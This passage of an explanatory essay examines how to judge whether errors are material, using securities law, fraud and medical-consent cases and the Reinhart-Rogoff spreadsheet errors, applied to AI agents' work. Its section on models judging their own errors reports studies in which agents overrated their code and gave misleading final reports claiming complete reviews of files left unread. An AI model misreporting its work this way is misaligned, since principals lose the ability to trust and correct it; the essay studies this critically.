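Munter had noticed the same tendency. He wrote that some analyses seemed biased towards finding an error immaterial, and that an objective analysis must set aside consequences such as a falling share price or executives having to pay back bonuses. Companies also used the bulletin's factors in reverse, arguing that a large error was immaterial because it had not, for example, turned a loss into a profit. He wrote that the larger an error is, the harder it becomes for such factors to outweigh its size.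 He also rejected the argument that an error was immaterial because investors ignore that part of the accounts, since the same argument would excuse almost any error.

Munter also noted that corrections made without a formal reissue of the accounts rose from about 35 per cent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 per cent in 2020. Some people attribute this mainly to better controls and audits, which would leave fewer serious errors to correct, but the figures alone are not enough to tell whether they are right.

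### Models as judges of their own errors

An agent is not necessarily a neutral judge of its own work, even though it has no share price to protect. Most of the recent research is about whether models can tell that their work is wrong, not how much an error matters. It is still relevant because an agent cannot report an error it does not recognise.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models write changes to software for 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the probability that each change worked:

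| Model | Average estimate | Changes that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact gaps may be out of date. Although GPT rated its own changes more highly than other models' changes, Gemini preferred GPT's to its own, so simple favouritism does not explain the gaps. The estimates were too high whether a model was rating its own changes or another's, so handing the work to a different company's model may not be enough.

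Kaddour and colleagues got somewhat better results when they told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed changes that it rated at least 70 per cent likely to work fell from 72 to 45 per cent. With GPT, though, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so the agent had become more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart.

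Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate the same work as more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output, especially when the work is wrong. Merely telling a model that it had written the work did not have this effect. A developer can therefore reduce the bias by giving the work to the reviewer in a new conversation.

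Final reports have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one assigned file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Runs that overclaimed were more likely than runs that opened every file to miss defects the researchers had planted.

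Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared the builders' final reports with the record. Nine reports contained claims that the record contradicted, and all nine described the work as complete. Another 21 reports admitted that the work had failed or was only partly done, and the record contradicted none of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a principal with little time should check claims of success first.

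There is also evidence that agents can be harsh critics of their own work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to write a research paper on a question that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, and required them to get AI reviews of their drafts along the way. In dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the problems that the human researchers later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of fixing the research. The experiment covered only two papers, and the human researchers rejected both.

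When an agent can correct an error itself, doing so is better than adding a caveat. American companies must also keep reasonably accurate books, even where an error is immaterial to investors. The SEC staff says that under this rule, leaving a known error in place is unlikely to be reasonable if correcting it would involve little cost or delay. A company may have to reopen several years of accounts to correct an error, but an agent that finds the bakery's growth rate is 3 per cent, not 9, only has to change the report, and it can do that without deciding whether the error is material.

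If the agent cannot fix a problem, such as the missing weeks in December, it can describe the gap and let the owner decide whether it is minor.

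## Escobar and Montgomery: materiality when the reader is known

An owner who decides for herself whether a gap is minor may care about things most people would ignore. The tests for company accounts make little allowance for this, because a company writes for thousands of investors it will never meet. Fraud law has a rule for people who do know their reader.

American courts often take this rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law that legal scholars compiled. *Materiality of the Representation*, a text for Arizona lawyers, quotes the relevant part, section 538(2). A fact is material if either of these is true:

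- A reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do in the transaction.
- The person making the statement knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient regards it as important or is likely to.

The second branch covers reasons that few other people share. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Materiality* (2016) gives an example from contract law, which has a similar rule. If a seller mistakenly says that a house dates from 1922 when it dates from 1923, the buyer normally can't get out of the contract. But the error is material if the seller knew that the buyer had sentimental reasons for wanting a house from 1922.

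Suppose the bakery owner buys flour only from Yorkshire mills, because her family farmed there. Her agent recommends a mill that it says is in Yorkshire but is two miles over the border in Lancashire. Most bakers wouldn't care, so the error is immaterial under the first branch, but it is material under the second if she told the agent about her preference.

The second branch suits agents well because the principal has described the task and may also have handed over her files and emails. If the agent read her letter to the mill while doing the task, it had reason to know about Yorkshire even though she left it out of her instructions. If she had never mentioned Yorkshire to anyone, this branch wouldn't apply.

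### Counsellors without licences

Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, received counselling for five years at a clinic called Arbour. Medicaid, the American public health programme for poor and disabled people, paid for it. In May 2009 she reacted badly to a drug that someone at the clinic had prescribed for bipolar disorder and had a seizure. She had another seizure in October and died, aged 17.

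An Arbour counsellor then told Yarushka's mother and stepfather, Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, that few of the staff were licensed to provide mental health counselling. Of the five people who had treated Yarushka, only one was properly licensed. The supposed psychiatrist was a nurse with no authority to prescribe drugs unsupervised. The supposed psychologist had a doctorate from an unaccredited internet college.

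The parents sued Arbour's owner, Universal Health Services, under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court before any trial, so the Court assumed that the parents' account was true. Justice Thomas wrote the Court's opinion in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), which lawyers usually call *Escobar*.

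Arbour's bills used codes for services such as individual therapy and did not mention the missing licences. Thomas called such claims half-truths and compared them to what a land seller says when he tells the buyer about two planned roads but not about a third that might cut the property in half. By listing two roads, the seller implies that there are no others. An agent that reports two gaps in the till records likewise implies that there isn't a third.

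The lower courts had disagreed about how to tell which broken rules mattered. The trial court dismissed the case because, with one exception, the rules were not conditions of payment. The appeals court held that they were, and that this settled the question of materiality. Thomas rejected both approaches. Quoting a treatise on contracts, he wrote that materiality looks to "the effect on the likely or actual behavior of the recipient". Labeling a rule a condition of payment is some evidence of that effect, but it doesn't decide whether breaking the rule is material.

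He gave two examples of why a requirement's label doesn't settle whether it is material. If the government orders guns and forgets to specify that they must shoot, a supplier of guns that don't shoot cannot claim it didn't know this mattered. If the government requires a health contractor to use American-made staplers, and could withhold payment over foreign ones, the contractor's failure to disclose that it uses foreign staplers is not automatically material, though the government's lawyers had argued that it was.

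A principal's instructions are a similarly imperfect guide to what is material. The bakery owner may not say that her new ordering page must actually pass orders on to the shop, because that is too obvious to mention. She may also say that the report must use British spelling. She would then be within her rights to send it back over the word "color", but she almost certainly won't. Marking every instruction "essential" wouldn't help. Thomas pointed out that if the government labelled thousands of rules as conditions of payment, that wouldn't help contractors decide which to put first.

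### What acceptance proves

According to the law firm Akin Gump, several courts before *Escobar* treated the actual behaviour of government employees as irrelevant to materiality. Thomas made it important evidence. If the contractor knows that the government consistently refuses to pay claims because of a certain defect, that helps to show the defect is material. If the government pays a claim in full despite "actual knowledge" of the defect, that is "very strong evidence" that the defect is immaterial.

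The condition about knowledge matters a great deal. Massachusetts paid Arbour's claims without knowing about the licences, so the payments don't show whether it cared about them.

The same is true when a principal accepts an agent's work. If the bakery owner relies on the agent's report and signs the lease, her acceptance is no evidence that the wrong growth rate was immaterial, because she didn't know it was wrong. If the agent had told her that it couldn't confirm the spelling of her supplier's name, and she had used the report anyway, that would be good evidence that the spelling didn't matter to her. Someone who merges an agent's code without reviewing it has also accepted it, but knows even less about its errors. A developer who treats accepted work as free of material errors is therefore mostly measuring whether users noticed the errors.

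Knowing that agents make mistakes is not enough either. Thomas wrote about knowledge that "certain requirements were violated", which means particular defects. Ending every report with a warning that it may contain errors doesn't give the owner that kind of knowledge.

Even when a user knows about an error, her acceptance of the work can be misleading evidence of whether the error was material. An owner who spots a wrong rent figure ten minutes before she meets the landlord may correct it by hand and take the report along because she has no time to get another. Payment is also a poorer guide for agents than for Medicaid, since many users pay a flat subscription and have no separate bill to refuse. Once the owner knows of the error, whether she corrects the figure, recalculates something or changes her plans is better evidence than whether she accepts or pays for the report.

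Thomas's use of the recipient's behaviour also doesn't quite fit the Restatement. The Restatement joins its two branches with "or", so the second can only add to the list of material facts. If a reasonable person would care about a fact, it stays material even when this recipient doesn't. Under *Escobar*, however, a recipient's indifference can count against materiality. For an agent's work, counting that indifference seems safe as long as the principal is the only reader. The owner may not mind that the chart is labelled "weekly sales", but the bank officer who later reads it has not agreed to overlook the mistake.

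### The paint supplier

The US Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025) arose from two contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transport department required bidders to give part of the work to a "disadvantaged business", a small firm whose owners meet federal criteria of social and economic disadvantage. Stamatios Kousisis, who managed the projects for a painting company called Alpha, promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from such a firm, Markias. But Markias supplied no paint. It earned about $170,000 for passing invoices and cheques between Alpha and the real suppliers.

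The department was satisfied with the painting. Kousisis and Alpha argued that they could not have defrauded it because it had got its money's worth. The Court disagreed and upheld their convictions. A person who uses a material lie to get someone to sign a contract can be guilty of fraud even if the victim loses nothing financially.

Similarly, suppose the bakery owner asks an agent to order cake boxes from a workshop that employs disabled people. The agent buys equally good boxes elsewhere for the same price and reports that they came from the workshop. She has lost no money, but the agent knew she cared where the boxes came from and told her something false about it.

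Without a requirement of financial loss, courts must rely more on materiality to separate fraud from everyday misstatements. Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope* (2025) expects future cases of this kind to depend on it. Yet the Court left the exact test open, because Kousisis and Alpha had not disputed that their lies were material. It set out both branches of the Restatement test, which the defendants favoured. The government proposed a test that sounds narrower, under which a misstatement is material only if it goes to "the very essence" of the bargain. According to SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, the government is unlikely to retreat from this position in later cases.

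The choice could have mattered to Kousisis. Thomas joined the Court's opinion but wrote separately that he seriously doubted whether the promise about Markias met the narrower test. The contracts were for repairing bridges, but they ran to more than a thousand pages and also covered such things as American steel and materials made by convicts. However, they expressly called a failure to use a disadvantaged business "a material breach".

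The two branches are better for judging an agent's work than a test of whether an error goes to the essence of what was ordered. The owner asked for an analysis of sales, so a wrong rent figure in the analysis hardly goes to the essence of her order, but she may still use that figure when she negotiates the lease.

### A risk the doctor did not mention

In Britain, a similar pair of tests governs what doctors must tell their patients. The main judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015) established them.

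Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was bigger than usual but did not tell her about shoulder dystocia, in which the head comes out but the shoulders get stuck. The risk was 9 to 10 per cent for diabetic mothers.

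McLellan did not mention the risk because the worst outcomes were much rarer. When a diabetic mother's baby got stuck, the chance of injury to the nerves of the baby's arm was about 0.2 per cent. The risk that the umbilical cord would become trapped and cause cerebral palsy or death was below 0.1 per cent. Montgomery's son got stuck and took 12 minutes to deliver. He was left with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

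McLellan testified that if she mentioned the risk, most women would say, "I'd rather have a caesarean section", which she did not think was in mothers' interests. This is a strange reason for treating the risk as unimportant, because a fact that would change most patients' decisions is highly material.

McLellan would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. Her estimate was 3.9, so an error of less than 3 per cent was enough to hide that the baby would be over her own threshold. She had estimated the weight at 38 weeks, although she planned to induce labour five days after that, and she accepted that using the right date would have put the estimate above 4. She also ignored the scan's margin of error of 10 per cent either way, which gave a range of roughly 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms.

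### Whose judgment counts

The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery. They followed a precedent that normally allowed a doctor to stay silent about a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the silence as proper, and the health board's experts said that it was proper in this case. The judges also held that the relevant risk was the small risk of grave injury, not the 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck.

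The UK Supreme Court replaced the test with a two-branch test like the Restatement's. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient probably would. McLellan ought to have told Montgomery about the risk of shoulder dystocia. PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a summary by an association of negligence barristers, describes the question as one of patient autonomy, which should be decided by courts rather than experts.

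Medical opinion couldn't settle whether the risk was material, because that depends partly on what matters to the patient. An obstetrician knows better than her patient how often shoulders get stuck and what happens next, but she has no special knowledge of how much the patient would mind a frightening emergency, or how the patient would weigh it against an operation. The mother can be harmed too. Kerr and Reed cite guidance that 11 per cent of cases lead to heavy bleeding after the birth, so a doctor who considers only grave injuries to the baby is deciding for the patient which harms count.

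An agent may be in McLellan's position. It may know more statistics than the bakery owner and correctly calculate that three missing weeks of till records probably change the growth rate by less than half a percentage point. But it is up to the owner whether to sign a ten-year lease with that uncertainty. The agent can still recommend signing, just as McLellan could have advised against a caesarean.

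Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but she had not asked about specific risks. The trial judge thought this mattered, and McLellan said she would have answered a direct question. But Montgomery had never heard of the risk she was supposed to ask about. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must engage in dialogue with their patients, and that the significance of a risk "cannot be reduced to percentages". This duty of dialogue goes further than the Restatement's "has reason to know", which could cover only information the speaker already has. Under the *Montgomery* rule, an agent's job would include asking the user what the work is for.

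### What freelancers call minor

Some evidence suggests that people who do delegated work misjudge what their clients consider important. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers who use AI, surveyed another 100, and asked 145 clients matching questions. They then showed the clients' written AI policies to 100 new freelancers and asked what the policies allowed.

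Freelancers and clients both gave examples of "minor" and "major" tasks for AI, and agreed that proofreading was minor. Freelancers also thought drafting emails was minor, while clients said it depended on the recipient and counted emails to customers as major. Freelancers tended to call data analysis minor unless the data were sensitive. Clients called it major if it was the main part of the job. Written policies didn't fix this, and freelancers misjudged specific uses most often under policies that allowed AI only for "minor tasks" or "major tasks", because the two groups understood those words differently.

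Many freelancers also read too much into a client's silence. Nearly two-thirds believed clients could recognise AI work most of the time, and one took a lack of comment as a "silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence at 3.1 out of 5 on average. So a freelancer may think the client has knowingly accepted the use of AI when the client doesn't know about it. Of the 41 interviewed, 16 disclosed their use of AI only if asked, which was also McLellan's policy.

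The study is about the use of AI, not about errors, and its freelancers are people. But an agent could easily make their mistake about customer emails, because a short email takes little work to write, no matter who will read it.

### One imagined reader or the real one

Critics have long complained that the reasonable investor doesn't exist. A pensioner living on dividends, a day trader and an insurance company want different things from the same accounts, but the law replaces them with one sensible person, and judges decide what that person would think. They sometimes dismiss cases because a company's boast was "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on. Terrell cites Stefan Padfield's article *Is Puffery Material to Investors? Maybe We Should Ask Them*.

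Terrell also notes that the definition may be circular. A fact is material if it would have "significantly" altered the total mix, and "significant" may mean much the same as "material".

The main reply is that if any reader's private concerns could make an error material, nobody could know in advance what they had to get right. A company cannot find out what every shareholder cares about, but it can work out what a sensible one would want to know and write its accounts accordingly. The US Supreme Court made a related point in *Kousisis* when it preferred materiality to a test of whether the victim got what he paid for. It said that materiality is an objective standard, whereas the answer under the other test often lies "in the eye of the beholder".

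This reply works well for company accounts but less well for agents. The second branch is also fair, since it covers only concerns that the maker knows or has reason to know about, and an agent that has read about the Yorkshire mills has been warned. *Montgomery* also brings the reasonable person closer to the actual one, by putting her in the patient's position, so that she too is short, diabetic and worried about the size of her baby. The imagined bakery owner should likewise have a lease to sign and a threshold of 6 per cent.

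It is hard to decide how far "reason to know" extends. An owner who gives her agent access to ten years of email has probably mentioned everything she cares about somewhere in it. It would be harsh to hold a human assistant responsible for knowing all of it. An agent can search it all in minutes, so perhaps it should be held to a higher standard. But a remark from 2017 may no longer be true, and asking her is more reliable.

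### The same £380

Two bakers each made a profit of £49,620 last year. Each asks an agent for the figure, and each agent rounds it to £50,000. The error is £380, or 0.8 per cent.

The first baker is drafting a talk for her local business club. Telling the audience that she made £50,000 instead of £49,620 is an immaterial error, because nobody would think any differently of her if she gave the exact figure.

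The second copies the figure into her tax return. Suppose tax is 20 per cent of profit, and businesses with profits below £50,000 get £1,000 off the bill. She should pay £8,924, but with the rounded figure she pays £10,000, of which £76 is tax on profit she didn't make and £1,000 is the discount she lost. Any reasonable person filing a return would care about that, so the error is material under the first branch.

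The second branch can change the result for the talk. If the first baker had told her agent that she never rounds a profit up, because her father used to and went bankrupt, then £50,000 would be a material error in her talk as well. The agent would have known that she would mind the error, even though few other speakers would.

If neither baker says what the figure is for, the agent can write "£49,620, or about £50,000". The exact figure also helps if the first baker finds her old notes in January and fills in her own tax return from them.

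## Data analysis: the errors in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt study

The bakers' £380 came from rounding one figure. A data analysis takes many steps, and several errors can affect the same number, so it is often hard to tell which of them mattered. Economists have separately measured the effect of each error in Reinhart and Rogoff's debt study.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a short paper on economic growth under high public debt. They sorted each year from 1946 to 2009 for 20 rich countries into four groups by the ratio of the country's public debt to its GDP, the value of everything it produced that year. Average growth was 4.1 per cent a year in the group with the least debt, 2.8 per cent in both middle groups, and −0.1 per cent in the group with debt above 90 per cent of GDP.

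Politicians who wanted to cut government debt after the financial crisis often cited the paper. Congressman Paul Ryan used it as his only evidence on how high debt affects growth in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet to three economists at the University of Massachusetts who had failed to reproduce the result from the public data. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated average growth for the group above 90 per cent in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* and got 2.2 per cent.

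### One bad year in New Zealand

Ten of the 20 countries had debt above 90 per cent of GDP at some point. The table shows their average growth in those years, first as Reinhart and Rogoff calculated it and then with every available year included.

| Country | Years above 90% | Growth in the published average | Growth with every year included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | missing | 3.8% |
| Belgium | 25 | missing | 2.6% |
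| Canada | 5 | missing | 3.0% |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | −7.9% | 2.6% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Average | | −0.1% (each country counts equally) | 2.2% (each year counts equally) |

Adding up the seven published figures and dividing by seven gives −0.1. Without New Zealand, the other six would average more than 1 per cent. Herndon and colleagues found three main reasons for the gap between the two averages:

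- **The spreadsheet error.** The formula for the average covered 15 rows instead of 20, so it skipped the first five countries in the alphabet: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90 per cent, but Belgium did for 25 years.
- **The excluded years.** Reinhart and Rogoff left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7, 11.9 and 10.8 per cent in three of its four missing years and shrank by 9.9 per cent in the other. That left only 1951, when it shrank by 7.6 per cent.
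- **The weighting.** Reinhart and Rogoff first averaged the years within each country and then averaged the countries. New Zealand's one year therefore counted as much as Britain's 19.

Someone also miscopied New Zealand's −7.6 as −7.9 in the summary sheet, which moved the overall average from about −0.03 to −0.07. After rounding, the average changed from 0.0 to −0.1, so economies with high debt appeared to shrink instead of staying the same size.

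### Which error mattered most

The spreadsheet error became the best known of the three, perhaps because anyone who has used a spreadsheet can understand it. Herndon and colleagues measured its effect by recalculating the average with every combination of the three.

| Cause | Average growth if this is the only cause present | Average growth if this is the only cause removed | Average contribution to the gap |
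|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% | 0.3% | 0.3 points |
| Excluded years | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.9 points |
| Weighting | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.0 points |

The average is 2.2 per cent without the three errors and 0.0 with all of them. Each error alone lowers the average by only 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2, because the excluded years and the weighting increase each other's effect. If each year counts equally, one terrible year in New Zealand hardly matters among dozens of others. If each country counts equally but no years are missing, New Zealand's average is 2.6 per cent. Together, the two errors leave New Zealand with only that terrible year and give it the weight of a whole country.

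Each cause's share of the gap therefore depends on the order in which the causes are removed. The last column of the table averages each share over all six possible orders. On average, the spreadsheet error explains about a seventh of the gap.

SEC staff told companies to consider errors both individually and together, and this case is a good reason to do so. A reviewer who tested each cause separately against a correct spreadsheet would have found three equally small problems.

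### The authors' reply

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once and without excuses in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, but denied that it affected their central message. Their original paper also reported median growth of 1.6 per cent when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP, and average growth of 1.7 per cent above the same threshold in data going back to 1790. Its opening paragraph said that median growth was about one percentage point lower in countries with high debt. The recalculation by Herndon and colleagues also shows lower growth above 90 per cent, at 2.2 per cent compared with 3.2 per cent in the group just below. Reinhart and Rogoff argued that a one-point gap is serious because periods of high debt last 23 years on average.

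In *TSC*'s terms, this is an argument about the total mix. A careful reader who saw an average of −0.1 next to a median of 1.6 had reason to suspect that a few extreme values were pulling the average down. But the same paragraph also described average growth as "several percent lower", and the spreadsheet error and the missing years affected the medians too, so the reader was checking one faulty figure against another.

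About three weeks later, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) published corrected figures in *Errata*, keeping their own weighting. Fixing the spreadsheet formula raised average growth at debt above 90 per cent of GDP to 0.3 per cent. Adding New Zealand's data for 1948 and 1949, which their summary table had listed as included, raised the average to 1.0 per cent. They also tried a different growth series for the country, which raised it to 2.0 per cent.

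The second change is surprising because 1951, the year that did most to lower the published average, may have been a boom. The original series put a wool boom in 1950 and the slump after it in 1951. New Zealand's historical statistics put both a year later and show the economy growing by about 14 to 16 per cent in 1951. Reinhart and Rogoff thought it was not obvious which dating was right, though Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, described the fault as a probable transcription error in the source. By Reinhart and Rogoff's own figures, New Zealand mattered several times as much as the famous formula error.

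With the newer series for New Zealand, the gap in median growth also shrank, from a full percentage point to 0.4 points. Median growth was now 2.9 per cent in the group just below 90 per cent and 2.5 per cent in the group above it. Even the median, which Reinhart and Rogoff preferred, therefore depended on a few years of data from one country.

### Mistakes and choices

People usually don't defend a plain mistake once someone points it out. Nobody defended the formula that skipped Belgium or the copying of −7.6 as −7.9. The omission of 1948 and 1949 also counts as a plain mistake, since Reinhart and Rogoff called adding those years a coding correction.

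Unlike the study's other disputed features, the weighting is a choice Reinhart and Rogoff would make again. They gave each country equal weight so that the results would not depend mainly on a few countries with long spells of high debt, such as Greece and Japan. In *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), a technical reply for the New York Times, they quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no deep flaw in their method and no obvious advantage in the alternative. Herndon and colleagues called the weighting inappropriate, but conceded that there is an argument for something like it. One year in a country's history tends to resemble the next, so 19 years of British data do not contain 19 times as much information as one year from New Zealand. The best weight for Britain is probably somewhere between one and 19 times New Zealand's.

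The other excluded years are harder to classify. Reinhart and Rogoff said that they had only just added some of the early data, including New Zealand's, and had not yet checked them. They strongly objected to the suggestion that they had picked years to suit their argument. They had also left out Spain's data for 1959 to 1980, which would have strengthened their case because its debt was low and its growth averaged 6.1 per cent. But Herndon and colleagues point out that the paper kept the United States for 1946 to 1949, when its economy shrank in three of the four years, while leaving out fast growth in other countries in the same period. Reinhart and Rogoff did not disclose these exclusions in the 2010 paper.

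Someone checking an agent's analysis could sort its faults in the same way. A defensible choice of method is not an error, but failing to mention it may be a material omission if another reasonable choice would have given a very different answer. Suppose the bakery owner asks how well her market stalls do on average, having run one every Saturday for a year and another at a single rained-off fair. An agent could give each stall equal weight or each day equal weight, and the first method would make stalls look much worse. The agent can calculate both averages in seconds. The owner needs to see both if they fall on different sides of her threshold, but one is enough if they hardly differ.

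### What a finance minister would have done

A hypothetical finance minister will cut spending to keep debt below 90 per cent of GDP only if growth is at least 2 percentage points lower above that level than just below it. The table uses Reinhart and Rogoff's own corrections.

| Version of the analysis | Growth just below 90% | Growth above 90% | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.8% | −0.1% | 2.9 points | Cut |
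| Spreadsheet formula fixed | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2 points | Cut |
| New Zealand changed as well | 2.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 points | Don't cut |

Fixing only the famous formula error would leave this minister's decision unchanged, but a colleague with a threshold of 2.5 points would change her mind.

No version of the table shows what cutting the debt would achieve, because slow growth can also cause high debt. A recession lowers tax revenue and makes governments borrow. Reinhart and Rogoff called causality the frontier question for research. A minister who took the gap in growth between high and lower debt levels as the effect of debt would have misused the averages even if they had been calculated correctly.

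### Putting a price on an error

For a decision about money, it is possible to calculate what an error costs. The *decision loss* of an error is the expected value of the choice the user would make on the corrected analysis, minus the expected value of the choice she makes on the delivered one. Both values use the corrected facts:

decision loss = value of the choice based on the corrected analysis − value of the choice based on the delivered analysis

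The loss is zero if she would make the same choice either way. It cannot be negative if she always picks the best option on the facts she has, because her choice on the corrected facts is then the best one on those facts. The definition uses expected values so that luck does not count. If a bad investment happens to make money, the error that led to it still caused an expected loss.

Suppose an American tea merchant has $20,000 to spend and asks an agent how well her past advertising worked. The agent reports that each dollar of advertising brought in $1.12 of extra profit, before subtracting that dollar. But it counted some orders twice, and the true figure is $1.03. Whether the error matters depends on what else she could do with the money. If she would otherwise leave it unspent, her threshold is $1.00. If she could use it to pay off a loan and save 5 per cent in interest, her threshold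 is $1.05.

| Threshold | Choice at $1.12 | Choice at $1.03 | Loss per dollar | Loss on $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Advertise | Advertise | none | none |
| $1.05 | Advertise | Pay off the loan | 2 cents | $400 |
| $1.10 | Advertise | Use the money elsewhere | 7 cents | $1,400 |
| $1.15 | Use the money elsewhere | Use the money elsewhere | none | none |

At a threshold of $1.05, the report leads her to spend a dollar on advertising that brings in $1.03 when she could have had $1.05, a loss of 2 cents. The error is 9 cents in every row, but the loss approaches 9 cents only if her threshold is just under $1.12.

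If the agent doesn't know her threshold, it can consider a range. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0.95 to $1.15. The error reverses her choice if the threshold falls between $1.03 and $1.12, which is 9 cents of the 20-cent range, so the chance of a reversal is 9 ÷ 20 = 45 per cent. A reversal loses her from 0 to 9 cents per dollar, or 4.5 cents on average. The expected loss is therefore 0.45 × 4.5 cents, about 2 cents per dollar, or $405 on $20,000.

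An error half as large would cost only a quarter as much. If the agent had reported $1.075, the chance of a reversal would be 22.5 per cent and the average loss after a reversal would be 2.25 cents, for an expected loss of about $101 on $20,000. Small errors near a threshold can reverse a decision, but the user loses little because the two options were nearly equally good.

The expected loss also gives a rough limit on how much checking is worthwhile. If one report in five contains an error like the double counting, and a check would always find it, the check is worth up to $81 to her.

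A much larger error can cost nothing. If the agent reports $2.40 and the true figure is $1.90, the error is 50 cents, more than five times the previous one. But she should advertise with either figure at any threshold from $0.95 to $1.15, so the decision loss is zero. This is true only if she is just deciding whether to advertise. If she also uses the figure to decide whether to spend $20,000 or $60,000, the error may be costly. Because the legal test requires less than a reversed choice, an error with no decision loss can still be material.

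### When nobody knows the decision

To do the calculation for the tea merchant, an agent needs a list of her options, the value of each, and some idea of her threshold. It often has none of these. The result also depends heavily on the range it assumes for her threshold. If the threshold could lie anywhere from $0.50 to $1.50, the chance of a reversal falls from 45 to 9 per cent, although neither the report nor the truth has changed. An agent that wanted to call its error harmless would only have to assume a wide enough range. Asking her what she would do with the money is more useful than making the formula more elaborate.

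Later readers, like the bank officer who may see the bakery report, are a bigger problem. Each may lose money separately, so a low figure for the first reader does not limit the total. Herndon and colleagues counted more than 500 works in Google Scholar that mentioned the debt paper and 76 prominent media features on its authors' website. Nobody could have listed all those readers' thresholds in 2010. The losses would also have been hard to express in dollars, since a minister who cuts spending has to weigh growth against hospitals and pensions.

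An agent that doesn't know what decision its work will inform can still ask which figures a reader is likely to reuse on their own. In the debt paper, that figure was average growth when debt was above 90 per cent of GDP, which people could quote without the medians.

### Human and AI teams looking for errors

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, ran the AI Replication Games to test whether AI helps to find errors like Reinhart and Rogoff's. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some had to let it lead with as little human guidance as possible. All tried to reproduce results from published social science papers and to find errors in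 the data and code.

The researchers counted major errors separately from minor ones. An earlier mass reproduction of papers in economics and political science shows one way to divide them. According to *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a quarter of those papers contained coding errors even after the reviewers set aside minor issues, such as missing software packages and wrong file paths. A missing package usually stops the program, so the user notices immediately. But Reinhart and Rogoff's formula ran without an error message and produced a believable number.

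*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) summarises a comparison of human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did better than AI-led teams. But human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the others, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. The AI-led teams were especially weak at spotting code that ran but mishandled the data because it was based on a wrong idea.

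A journal published the study in May 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), but the experiment took place before the 2025 working paper, with the versions of tools such as ChatGPT available then. The results do not show how well today's agents would do.

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* proposes a system that writes code, runs it, and revises it until the output matches the published results. This can catch mistakes that a reader of the code would miss, but a match does not prove that the published result is right. A system that stopped when it got −0.1 for countries with high debt would have reproduced the errors behind that figure, including the skipped countries and the miscopied cell. Herndon and colleagues also began by reproducing the published figure, but they found the errors by examining how the spreadsheet produced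 it. They needed the working spreadsheet for both steps. A principal who wants to check an agent's analysis later should therefore ask for the code and data as well as the report.

Current agents still leave out rows that belong in the answer. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) gave 20 configurations of AI models 70 requests that professionals had written about spreadsheets and similar data files. One request was about rent changes at a set of properties. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 missed three tenancies that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. They were on a separate sheet, and a filter hid one of them. An owner who used the answer to forecast her rental income would have had no sign that anything was missing.

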